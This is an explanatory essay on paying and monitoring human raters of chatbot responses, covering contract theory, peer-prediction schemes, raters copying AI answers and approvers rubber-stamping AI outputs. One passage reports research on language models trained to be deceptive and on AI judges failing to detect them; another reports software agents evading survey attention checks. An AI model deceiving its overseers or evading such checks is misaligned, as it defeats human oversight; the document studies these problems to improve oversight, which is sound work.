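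Requiring reasons for a sample of choices takes less work than requiring them for all, but it works best if annotators choose before they know whether they will have to explain. Otherwise, they can save their effort for the choices they must explain. The audits may also have measured skill in English as well as care, because annotators had to write their explanations in English so that the vendor could check them, even if they had read the responses in Hindi, Italian, French or Portuguese. A careful reader with basic English might write "B is more clear and good", which is hard to distinguish from what someone who read nothing would write.

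## Can payment be designed so that honest effort pays best?

An employer who can estimate how careful a rater is can tie pay to that estimate. But the estimate is noisy, and raters adjust to whatever rule the employer sets. Many pairs of responses also have no right answer to pay for.

### The company, the rater and the contract

Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The principal (here the company) wants careful labels but sees only a noisy sample of their quality. The agent (the rater) decides how much of their own effort to put into being careful. A contract links the rater's pay to the sample.

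In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues let the rater choose the commitment rate η. The company's gain is

μ(η) − w

where w is the rater's pay and μ(η) is what labels made with that much care are worth to the company. The rater's gain is

G(w) − E(η)

where G(w) is how much the rater values the money and E(η) is the cost of the effort. The company chooses the contract that is best for itself, subject to two constraints:

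1. The rater must accept the job, so the rater's expected gain must be at least as large as the gain from turning it down.
2. The rater will then choose the η that makes the rater's own expected gain largest.

If the company could see η, it could ignore the second constraint and pay for an agreed level of care. In one of Liu and colleagues' simulations, the ideal level is about η = 0.94, because the last 6% of care would cost more than it is worth. But the company can't see η, and under flat pay the rater's best choice is η = 0. The question is how close a contract can get to the ideal when the company monitors n items.

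### A pass mark or proportional pay?

One simple contract pays a fixed bonus to raters who reach a pass mark, and another pays in proportion to measured quality. Liu and colleagues prove that the company's shortfall from the ideal shrinks as 1/√(n log n) with the pass mark and as 1/n with proportional pay. They also prove that no contract can beat the 1/n rate.

The earlier rater, who earns $0.50 a label, saves about 46 cents' worth of time on each label by guessing, or $458 over 1,000 labels. Suppose the company measures quality with repeated items, on which a careful rater gives the same answer 95% of the time and a guesser 50%. Care then raises the match rate by 45 percentage points, and each point takes $10.19 worth of the rater's time. If the company pays $500 for a 95% match rate and adds or deducts slightly more than $10.19 for each point above or below it, full care is the rater's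 best choice.

The rater's pay now depends partly on luck. Most people dislike that, so the company has to pay them extra, which causes the shortfall. The extra pay grows roughly with the square of the typical swing in pay. Quadrupling the number of repeated items halves the swing, so it cuts the extra pay to a quarter.

Suppose the company instead pays a $500 bonus for matching on at least 85% of the repeated items. With 100 repeats, a rater who weighs the expected bonus against the value of their time will take care on about 90% of items and miss the bonus 2.3% of the time. With 400 repeats, the same level of care would reduce the chance of missing it to about 0.01%. But the last few percentage points of care would then barely improve the chance of earning the bonus, so the rater takes care on only about 86% of items and misses the bonus 1.2% of the time.

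| Repeated items | Care chosen under the pass mark | Chance of missing the bonus | Typical swing in pay, pass mark | Typical swing in pay, proportional |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 90% | 2.3% | $75 | $22 |
| 400 | 86% | 1.2% | $54 | $11 |

The company could raise the pass mark to bring the rater back to 90%, but the chance of missing the bonus would still be about 1%. A pass mark motivates a rater only if more care would reduce the risk of failing, so better monitoring can't remove that risk.

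Let z be the number of standard errors by which the rater expects to clear the mark. The benefit of a little more care is proportional to √n × e^(−z²/2), and it must equal the burden of the extra effort, which doesn't depend on n. So z must grow like √(log n) as n grows. The chance of failure is roughly proportional to e^(−z²/2)/z, so it shrinks as 1/√(n log n).

Liu, Cai and colleagues show in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that the same rate holds for a much wider class of quality measures. They describe the rater as "shrinking" effort towards the level at which the bonus is lost.

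These rates describe what happens as n grows, so they don't show which contract is better with 20 monitored items. The quality of the monitoring also matters. To get equally close to an ideal of η = 0.9, proportional pay would need about 24 times as many monitored items with the earlier example's expert audits (c = 0.3) as with these repeats.

### Do the assumptions fit gig workers?

Both papers assume that raters dislike risk. Liu, Cai and colleagues cite experiments on how people make decisions, and add that the problem is trivial otherwise. For a rater who cares only about average pay, a single repeated item would be enough. In the example, the company would pay the rater about $551 if the two answers matched and charge about $467 if they didn't. Careful raters would be charged 5% of the time. Few people who depend on contract work would accept this, so risk aversion seems a safe assumption.

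The assumption that effort is continuous is also reasonable, since a rater can read a little less closely. The assumption matters because earlier work on raters who choose from a fixed list of effort levels found that the shortfall under a pass mark shrinks exponentially.

The assumption that the company knows the cost of effort is more doubtful. A rater who needs twice as long to read the responses saves far more than $458 by guessing, so $10.19 a point wouldn't be enough to make them careful. Raters also differ in consistency. A careful rater who matches their earlier answers 85% of the time would earn about $102 less than one who matches 95%, for the same work.

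The model also assumes a fixed number of labels and a rater who knows the contract and expects the company to honour it. A contractor whose project might end within days can't count on reaching the hundredth repeated item, and many contractors are unsure what standards they have to meet.

A contract also can't correct a bad measure. A rater who always picks the longer response gives the same answer every time an item is repeated, and would earn $551 for almost no effort.

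### Paying raters to match each other

When nobody knows the right answer, a company can base a rater's pay on how their answers compare with other raters' answers, which is called *peer prediction*. The obvious scheme is to pay for every match, but if careful raters match 80% of the time, they would all earn more by always answering "A", because they would then match 100% of the time.

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, fix this by comparing a rater's answer on each item with that of one other person who rated it, then subtracting the rate at which the two would match if each answer came from a different item.

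| How everyone answers | Matches on the same item | Matches on different items | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Carefully | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
| Always "A" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| By coin flip | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| At random, "A" 90% of the time | 82% | 82% | 0 |

In their model, everyone taking full care and reporting honestly is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no rater can do better by behaving differently if the others don't change. This equilibrium also pays every rater at least as much as any other.

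A rater's reward for care still depends on how careful the other raters are. Suppose the company pays $2 for each point of score. If everyone else is careful, taking care earns a rater 60 cents an item, which is more than the 46 cents it costs. If the others take care on only 70% of items, it earns 42 cents, and the rater does better by guessing. The scheme can therefore fail if raters expect each other to be careless.

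The reward also shrinks when one answer is much more common than the other. If each rater is right with probability p and a share h of the items deserve an "A", careful raters score on average

2(2p − 1)² × h(1 − h)

An 80% match rate on evenly split items implies a rater accuracy, p, of about 0.89. If only 1% of the items are harmful, raters with the same accuracy score 0.012 points on average instead of 0.30. The company would then have to pay about $39 a point to cover the 46 cents of effort, so a single match or mismatch could change a rater's pay by far more than the label is worth.

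Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a right answer, which careful raters usually find. This assumption is a serious limitation for preference labels. In the earlier example, seven raters prefer a blunt tone and three a gentle one. When everyone answers honestly, each of the three matches two of the other nine raters and scores 0.22 − 0.50 = −0.28. If one of them pretended to prefer bluntness, that rater would match seven of the nine and score +0.28.

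### Predicting what others will say

Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced peer prediction in 2005 for people who already have an opinion, such as customers who have used a product. Their scheme converts each person's answer into a forecast of what another person will say, then pays according to the forecast's accuracy. The payment formula is a *proper scoring rule*, which on average pays the most for the most accurate probabilities.

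For example, suppose that when one person likes a product, there is an 80% chance that another does too, and that when one dislikes it, the chance is 20%. One common rule pays the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what actually happened. Someone who likes the product expects a score of −0.50 for saying so and −1.33 for denying it. (The company can add a constant to make the payments positive.)

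The organiser has to know these probabilities in advance, and people can still earn more by all giving the same answer than by being honest. If everyone says they like the product, each person scores −0.22, compared with −0.50 for honesty. Dasgupta and Ghosh cite earlier research that found the same weakness.

Drazen Prelec's *Bayesian truth serum*, published in 2004, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. They earn more for accurate predictions and for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. The organiser doesn't need to know the probabilities.

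Suppose 30% of raters prefer the gentle tone, but raters predicted 20% on average. Under Prelec's formula, those who answer "gentle" earn the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or +0.41, while those who answer "blunt" earn the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or −0.13. Raters in the minority can therefore do well by answering honestly. The scheme relies on people expecting their own opinion to be more common than others expect it to be. Someone who prefers the gentle tone will then think the average prediction for it is too low, and that "gentle" is the answer most likely to prove more common than predicted.

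Prelec's guarantee requires very many raters for each question, whereas a company usually buys only a few labels per item. A later version works with small groups, but Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that raters earn the maximum reward if they all give the same answer. Both versions also add a question to every item, which is a lot of extra work when the original task is a single click.

### Comparing three responses

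Chen, Feng and Yu designed a scheme for preference labels in *Carrot and Stick* (2024) that needs only one click from each rater. Suppose a rater prefers response A to response B. The company finds two other raters, one who compared A with a third response, C, and one who compared B with C.

- If C beat B but lost to A, the three choices give the ranking A, C, B, and the first rater earns a bonus.
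- If C lost to B but beat A, the other two choices suggest that B is better than A, and the first rater pays a penalty.
- Otherwise, the rater's pay doesn't change.

If A really is better, C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. If those chances are 70% and 40%, for example, the rater expects to earn the bonus 42% of the time and pay the penalty 12% of the time. Someone who guesses earns nothing on average. To form these triangles, the company may need up to six times as many comparisons as it planned, although it may want many of them anyway for its training data.

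The proof assumes that the responses have an underlying order that raters perceive with some noise. Chen and colleagues tested the scheme on existing data on people's preferences for sushi and music. The data didn't fully meet their assumptions, but the scheme still gave people a stronger incentive to answer honestly than falsely. The people in these datasets had not been paid under the scheme, so the test could show what honesty would have earned them but not whether the scheme would have made them more honest.

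### When everyone takes the same shortcut

Subtracting the match rate on unrelated items makes it pointless for raters to agree to say "A" every time, but it doesn't stop them from profiting by all picking the longer response. They would then match on 100% of shared items but only 50% of different items, if the longer response is equally often on the left and the right. Their score would be 0.50, compared with 0.30 for careful raters. They would also do well under Chen and colleagues' scheme, because length gives a perfectly consistent ranking.

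Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) prove in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* that no payment scheme can guarantee that careful honesty pays best if it uses only the raters' own reports and is designed without knowing in advance how honest judgements are related. Such a scheme can't distinguish the signal the company wants from other signals the raters share. In the paper's main example, students who grade each other's essays can see length, formatting and grammatical errors at a glance, so they can base their grades on the same superficial features without conspiring.

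Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown propose having a trusted expert check some items, rewarding raters for agreeing with the expert on those, and paying a flat rate for the rest. They find that this needs fewer expert checks than combining the checks with any of the peer-prediction schemes they examined.

Adding peer prediction can force the company to check more labels, even though it seems to provide extra information. It also pays raters for the shortcut of picking by length, and the checks have to outweigh that pay. Suppose careful raters agree with the expert 80% of the time, raters who pick by length agree 50% of the time, and each disagreement costs a rater $20. With flat pay on unchecked items, the company has to check about 7.6% of labels to cover the 46 cents of effort. If it instead pays $2 per point of peer-prediction score on the unchecked items, picking by length earns $1.00 an item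 and care earns 60 cents. The company then has to check about 13.4% of labels to make care the better choice for the group.

Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as very wasteful at the scale needed. They also showed that even a tiny chance of a trusted rater on each item makes careful, honest rating essentially the only equilibrium of their scheme. In their model, a rater who makes no effort learns nothing about an item, so raters have no easily seen signal to agree on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown disagree because they assume such signals exist, which seems more realistic for chatbot responses, where length and formatting are visible at once.

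### Allowing for a known shortcut

A company that knows which shortcut raters take can correct for it. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction for raters who copy their answers from a language model. The company gets its own labels from a model and groups the items by label. Within each group, it calculates the score as before, as matches on the same item minus matches on different items. Raters who copy the same model give nearly the same answer to every item in a group, so their score is close to zero.

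They tested this on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot responses, each labelled by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters who copied GPT-4, answered at random, or usually gave the most common answer. The table shows the chance that a genuine rater scored higher than a cheater, where 50% is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average | Bottom tenth of simulations |
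| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Matches minus unrelated matches | 70% | 43% |
| Dawid–Skene | 68% | 41% |
| Adjusted for GPT-4's answers | 85% | 77% |

On three datasets of hateful, offensive or toxic comments, the adjustment improved the average by only one or two percentage points over the unadjusted score. When there were no copiers, the older methods often did better.

The adjustment works best when the company uses the same model as the cheaters, as it did in this test. When the models differed, copied answers often remained strongly correlated with human ones. Zhang, Pang and colleagues treated all the original raters as honest and paid nobody under the scheme, so they tested detection but not whether the payments would change behaviour.

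The same correction should work for length, although the company still has to think of a shortcut before it can correct for it. If the company compares raters separately on pairs where the longer response is on the left and pairs where it is on the right, anyone who always picks by length scores zero.

### Do people respond to these schemes?

Theorists have proposed more than 25 schemes for rewarding truthful answers, but the evidence that these schemes make people more truthful is limited and generally weak. *Trick or Treat*, by Gao, Mao and colleagues, reports the first controlled online experiment on peer prediction. Participants played a repeated game in real time, and under some payment rules they learned to coordinate on uninformative answers.

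Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite three other studies in which people did report truthfully, including Shaw and colleagues' pay experiment. Coordinating may be easier in a repeated game than on a labelling platform where raters don't know whose answers the company will compare with theirs. But contractors can talk in online forums, and on a project that lasts for months they have time to notice which answers pay.

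Few raters could work out from Prelec's formula that honesty pays best. A company can tell them that it does, but this only works if they trust the company, and raters who do might have answered honestly anyway. An expert check is much easier to explain. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown report that a system in which teaching assistants checked some ratings, and students earned a flat mark for the rest, worked well over three years in a large class.

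### Using peer prediction on language models

Language models don't have to understand a payment scheme, because training can adjust them towards whatever earns the highest score. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to score models' answers. A separate model, called the expert, predicts one model's answer to a question before and after seeing another model's answer. That other model's score is how much its answer improved the expert's prediction.

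An 8-billion-parameter model that earlier training had made deceptive recovered most of its lost truthfulness when trained on peer prediction scores, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. In tests of how well scores identified deceptive models, ordinary AI judges did worse than chance when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

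The basic guarantee requires everyone to start with the same beliefs about how answers are related. Qiu and colleagues call this requirement the biggest barrier to practical use. They prove that honesty is still approximately the best policy when beliefs differ, provided the models and experts come from the same population and there are enough of them. But a large pool doesn't remove a misconception that most of its members share, because an answer that repeats it also helps predict the others' answers.

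## What happens when raters let an AI do the rating?

Most of the tests and payment schemes described so far catch raters who guess, because guesses match other answers only by luck. A rater who pastes each pair of responses into a chatbot and copies its choice is harder to catch. Such a rater's labels agree with other people's, change little when an item is repeated, and are right on most golden questions, since chatbots are good at clear cases.

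In the commitment-rate model, a rater who isn't judging an item flips a coin. If the rater asks an AI instead, the chance of the label "A" becomes ηp + (1 − η)m, where η is the chance that the rater judges the item, p is the chance that a rater who judges it picks A, and m is the chance that the AI picks A. An AI's preference for long answers can therefore reverse a result that random guesses would only have weakened, as can any other shortcut that raters share.

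Attention checks don't help much, because chatbots follow simple instructions very reliably. According to *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (2026), online researchers treated careful, coherent answers as good data for two decades but can no longer do so.

Raters can use AI and still do the judging themselves, for example by having it translate a critique they have already written or check a date. A rater who lets the AI choose the better response has stopped judging, but may hand in similar work.

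### Contractors dismissed for using AI

In September 2026, Cox reported for the news site 404 Media that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do their work. According to internal documents, some projects had more than ten thousand contractors. One document contains rules for reviewers, who check other contractors' work and look for AI use. Reviewers may not use AI themselves, even for translation. They also may not use GPTZero or any other detection software, on the grounds that such tools are unreliable. Instead, they must judge the overall pattern of a contractor's work, and they must not explain what made them suspicious, because that would make AI use easier to hide.

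The evidence for the dismissals comes from people to whom Cox granted anonymity. Two of the three contractors on OpenAI projects said people had lost work for using AI. One said it happened "all the time" and that "tons" of people in a group of thousands had been caught. One admitted to using AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. These accounts make it likely that the dismissals weren't isolated, but they don't show what share of contractors used AI.

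Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor, the company that hired Katya. Mercor told Cox that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so. It also reported investing heavily in tools to detect misuse, but gave no error rate for them.

Reviewers look for repeated words, AI-style punctuation such as too many dashes, and very fast work. The first two signs appear only in writing, so they can't expose a contractor who asks a chatbot which response is better and then clicks a button.

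Even with prose, human readers did only slightly better than chance at recognising AI output, according to research cited in *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026). Suppose 500 of 10,000 contractors copy from an AI, and reviewers suspect 80% of them but also 5% of everyone else. The reviewers would suspect 400 contractors who copied and 475 who didn't.

Academic researchers have the same difficulty. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from online workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI-written answers, mostly from the style or suspiciously fast completion. Only five of the 44 had used detection software. Nine of the 155 admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

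### How common is it?

The available measurements come from crowd-work and survey sites, not from AI companies' own projects. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, June 2023) used keystrokes and a classifier trained to recognise AI text to estimate that 33–46% of MTurk workers had used a language model to summarise a research abstract.

The next month, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific and estimated that about a third of 168 workers had used AI (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*). The team then tried to reduce this share among another 720 workers by asking them not to use AI, making AI harder to use, or both. The table gives the estimated share who used it anyway.

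| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Asked to use their own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Asked not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Directly asking workers not to use AI, while also making it harder to use, cut AI use by almost half. Asking workers afterwards whether they had used it was a poor way to find the rest. The team had strong evidence, such as leftover text from the ChatGPT website, that 31 workers had used AI, but only 11 of them admitted it.

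The summaries that the classifier attributed to AI kept more of the abstract's essential keywords than the others (40% against 31%), but they were much more alike. This helps an employer who wants one good summary, but not one who wants to know how people summarise.

Summarising is tedious work that a chatbot can do easily, so these rates are probably near the top of the range for their time. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) measured AI use across ordinary work on Prolific. The study matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 people who used it at least weekly to 712,930 study submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. ChatGPT had contributed to only 1.0% of the submissions, with no detectable rise over time.

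Yet 68% of these workers had used ChatGPT on at least one submission. In a separate survey of 2,500 Prolific workers, only 11% of those who were asked directly admitted ever using AI on a study. Some may have been hiding it, but the 68% figure is also sensitive to small classifier errors. The observed workers had made about 1,750 submissions each on average. If the classifier wrongly flagged just one submission in 1,000, it would have an 83% chance of wrongly flagging a worker with that many submissions at least once. The same error rate would hardly affect the 1% figure, which matters more to data buyers.

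Just 21 of the 408 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions, and leaving them out reduced the rate from 1.0% to 0.4%. Sehgal and colleagues therefore recommend tracking workers across studies as well as checking individual answers.

Researchers approved 99.6% of assisted submissions for payment, almost the same rate as for unassisted ones. Where the instructions explicitly banned AI, researchers approved all 60 assisted submissions that had a payment decision. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or exact answers, but Prolific's detector screens only written answers.

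The rate among AI contractors could be higher or lower than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on longer and better-paid tasks and among heavier ChatGPT users, which suggests a higher rate for people who rate chatbots for a living. But contractors risk losing a job, while the Prolific workers risked almost nothing. The histories covered only ChatGPT, although most workers also used other AI services.

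Rates of suspected AI use also differ greatly between websites. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin gave the same short survey about drones to around 50 people each on Prolific and MTurk. They suspected AI-written answers from under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk. They relied heavily on copying and pasting as evidence, and had no independent way to confirm who had used AI.

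Copying and pasting is an ambiguous sign of AI use, since some people copy a question to translate it or look up a word. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of people copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. In the 2023 study on Prolific, the classifier attributed to AI only 55% of the summaries by workers who had copied text.

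### Respondents with no person behind them

A rater could also leave the whole job to software. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025), an automated respondent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. In the survey that Nakamura and Imai re-examined, only 69–81% of people passed each check. An employer who judged raters by such checks would rank the software above most people.

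The paper drew several replies, many from people with commercial ties. The survey firm Verasight accepts that the concern is serious but promises solutions in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025). In Research Live's *The right safeguards can protect public opinion polls from AI pollution*, an online-methods researcher calls the threat "massively overstated" on well-protected platforms.

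In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) make the most specific objection. They distinguish a person who asks a chatbot for help, software that completes a survey after a person supplies the link, and software that maintains an account on a survey platform for months undetected. Westwood demonstrated only the second, and the platforms' identity checks and long-term records are meant to stop the third. One member of the team works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

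They also object that Westwood withheld the code, so nobody can test the result independently. Westwood makes a similar complaint about a study funded by Prolific, which outsiders can't verify because Prolific hasn't given them its detection tool. The study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies as likely AI, and about 16% of 400 from MTurk. Its lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, thinks the flagged responses came from old-fashioned scripts, since they were much worse than a chatbot's answers.

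Academics have since published a test with open materials and a human baseline. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) selected five checks that people rarely fail and AI agents often do. Of 211 people who took the survey in person, 2.4% failed at least one. The rate was 6.0% on Prolific, 8.6% on Verasight and 41.0% on MTurk, which no longer accepts new customers. Some of those who failed may have been people pasting in answers, so these figures don't measure the share of automated respondents.

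One agent, built with full knowledge of the checks, evaded all those it attempted. It took 22.5 minutes and cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt that many such agents are in use. AI contractors would have more to gain, since 22.5 minutes pays $18.75 at $50 an hour, the median advertised rate for AI training work. They also don't need an undetectable agent, because a chatbot open in another browser tab is enough.

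### When AI labels are good enough

If an AI labels as well as a hired rater, an employer may prefer to use it openly. Hakimi and colleagues had six raters label German TikTok comments for hostility to immigrants, and also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Human labels for 3,800 comments cost $316, while GPT-5.2's labels for nearly 25,000 cost $28. Small classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels did better on a human-labelled test than those trained on the human labels.

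The AI supplied more than six times as many labels as the human raters, so its advantage doesn't show that each AI label was better. The advantage also depended on asking GPT-5.2 the same two questions the human raters answered, and other versions of the setup flagged too many comments about border control and economic competition. Hakimi and colleagues conclude that humans remain essential for evaluation.

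Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a way to decide when an AI can replace human raters. It needs at least three people who have labelled the same 50 to 100 items:

1. Leave out one person.
2. On each item, compare how closely the AI's label and that person's label match the labels of everyone else.
3. Repeat this for each person. The AI passes if it does as well as at least half of them, with some allowance for its lower cost.

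On nine of ten datasets, at least one of the six AI models passed with at least one version of the instructions. That is a generous standard, since an employer has to choose a model and instructions before knowing which will pass. But the models were also much weaker than today's.

The test compares the AI with the available human raters, so careless raters make it easier to pass. If two of the three raters secretly copied the AI under test, it would pass however bad its labels were. It would tie with each copier, and when the honest rater was left out, it would match the other two perfectly.

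A rater can also use AI without handing over the decision. Liu, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) while building a large preference dataset. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs with increasing amounts of help, and the team trained a reward model on each set. The scores are averages on reward-model benchmarks and don't measure the accuracy of the labels.

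| Data used to train the reward model | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Starting data only | 71.0 |
| Plus labels by people who saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Plus labels by people who also had AI-written notes on what to look for | 72.1 |
| Plus labels by people who followed the full procedure, with search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 |

Before the experiment, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided labelling could be due to chance. The 2.1-point gain from the full procedure is less likely to be. However, that procedure also required raters to look up facts and to have an AI run any code, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from AI advice and how much from checking. Some of the benchmarks test factual or mathematical correctness, where checking should help most.

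In a related experiment, letting AI models select the data without human guidance raised the score by only 0.1 points. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models they used as judges may have been too weak and that newer ones might do better. Their human raters could consult an AI but had to make the final decision themselves, and the rules prohibited relying on it completely.

### Losing an independent check

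An AI can be more accurate than a human rater and still be a poor check on another AI. Suppose a chatbot makes a factual error in 100 of 1,000 answers. A careful rater catches 60 of the errors and wrongly flags 90 correct answers, so 87% of the rater's verdicts are right. A second copy of the chatbot wrongly flags only 18 correct answers, but it catches just 20 of the errors because it makes the same factual mistakes. Although 90% of its verdicts are right, it misses 80 errors, twice as many as the rater.

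If the rater and the second copy work separately and their misses are unrelated, only 32 errors get past both, compared with 80 if the rater adopts its verdicts. The developer's records would then show that both a human and an AI had approved those 80 answers, and the developer could find their perfect agreement reassuring.

When a rating is a matter of taste, letting an AI do it loses information even if the AI makes no mistakes. Sehgal and colleagues found that 55% of assisted submissions contained AI-supplied answers to subjective or personal questions, such as the worker's own attitudes or preferences. A chatbot may correctly predict what most people would prefer, but the developer wanted to find out what this particular person prefers. A reward model trained on such answers learns to reproduce an AI's predictions of what people like.

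A developer who wants AI labels can buy them directly for about a tenth of a cent each, at the prices Hakimi and colleagues paid. To get a human opinion as well, the developer could have raters record their choice before consulting an AI, let them revise it afterward, and save both versions. Changes raters made after checking a fact would show where the AI had helped. A rater who always ended up agreeing with the AI, even on questions of taste, would need a closer look.

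## Do people who must approve AI outputs check them, and how can one tell?

An approver usually starts from the AI's output and only has to say yes or no, whereas a rater who consults an AI can record their own choice first.

Approving an output is easier than refusing it. Approval lets the work continue, while refusal usually means explaining the fault, fixing it or waiting for another attempt. Most of the outputs an approver sees are acceptable, so approving without checking, called *rubber-stamping*, is usually the right decision. When a rater compares two responses, by contrast, either one may well be better.

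Suppose an approver's time is worth $30 an hour to them, a check takes one minute, and 1% of outputs are faulty. Checking costs 50 cents an output, or $50 for each fault found, so the approver gains from checking only if a missed fault would cost them more than $50. If the AI improves until 0.1% of outputs are faulty, that threshold rises to $500. An approver with no stake in the result has no selfish reason to check at either fault rate.

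People who do read AI outputs may still defer to them. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. Automation bias and rubber-stamping both end in an approval, so one can't tell from the record alone whether the approver read the output and trusted it too much or never read it.

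### Rare errors are easier to miss

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the bags did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

Bored volunteers might do worse than professionals, so Wolfe and two colleagues repeated the test with radiologists in Boston. They slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work, at one or two a week, as Wolfe describes in Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* puts the miss rate in normal work at 30%. In the session, the six radiologists missed 12% of the same cancers. This may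 be partly because radiologists are more willing to report cancer in a test, where a false alarm doesn't send anyone for a biopsy.

The rarest targets are the hardest to find. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal items.

| Search | Targets missed when rare | Targets missed when more common |
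| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial baggage screening, 2005 | 30% (in 1% of bags) | 7% (in 50%) |
| Guns and knives in bags | About 40% (in 2% of bags) | About 20% (in 50%) |
| Mammograms read by radiologists | 30% (normal screening) | 12% (in 50% of cases) |
| Illegal items in a game | 73% (under 0.15% of the time) | 8% (over 1%) |

If approvers of AI outputs behave in the same way, they will catch a smaller share of errors as AI improves. At the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, an approver checking 1,000 outputs would miss 35 faults if 500 outputs were faulty and 3 if 10 were. Users are much better off with the more accurate AI, but the approver catches 70% of its faults, down from 93%. At one minute per output, the time spent per fault caught rises from about two minutes to nearly two and a half hours.

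The game also suggests that an approver can be good at spotting common faults and bad at spotting rare ones in the same work. A coding agent might edit the wrong line every day but delete a home directory only once in several years. Its user would get much more practice at catching wrong lines than at catching deletions.

These experiments involved images, and an approver reading a contract may behave differently. *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) also found that many misses happened because people got used to responding that there was no target and answered too quickly. When they could correct their last answer, they often did. Approvers may benefit from having a short time to undo a decision.

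A personal stake helps, though perhaps not enough. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the problem, but when reward and rarity conflicted, rarity affected people's searches more. Approvers may also lose the skill they need to check outputs. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators get less practice as a machine does more, and so are less prepared when it fails.

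### Checking figures labelled as an AI's

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,784 people on Prolific to check ten greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Participants saw each figure labelled "according to the AI" and marked it correct or incorrect. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong.

They varied three things at random:

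- Half of the participants had to enter the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. The others only had to mark it.
- The first three figures were either all correct or all wrong.
- Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of £1.95, if their accuracy was in the top 10%.

Beck and colleagues measured performance on the remaining seven figures, of which four were wrong. People who had to supply a correction marked fewer figures as incorrect, so they let more errors through but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), although the paper's abstract emphasises the missed errors. There was no difference in accuracy after the researchers adjusted for personal background and time spent.

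That offers little reassurance to an employer who uses approvers to prevent harm. Accepting a wrong dose can be far worse than querying a correct one, but an accuracy score counts each as one mistake. Beck and colleagues suggest that one group could judge the outputs and another could correct the rejected ones. The people judging would then not create extra work for themselves by rejecting an output.

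The bonus made no meaningful difference. With one winner in ten, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence, or 4% of the basic pay, an even smaller share than the 5-cent bonus that had little effect on Ho and colleagues' proofreaders. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already trying hard and that some of the figures were too difficult. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules about which emissions count.

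Seeing three wrong figures at the start didn't make people more suspicious of the rest. Their existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, while people who liked AI accepted more wrong figures.

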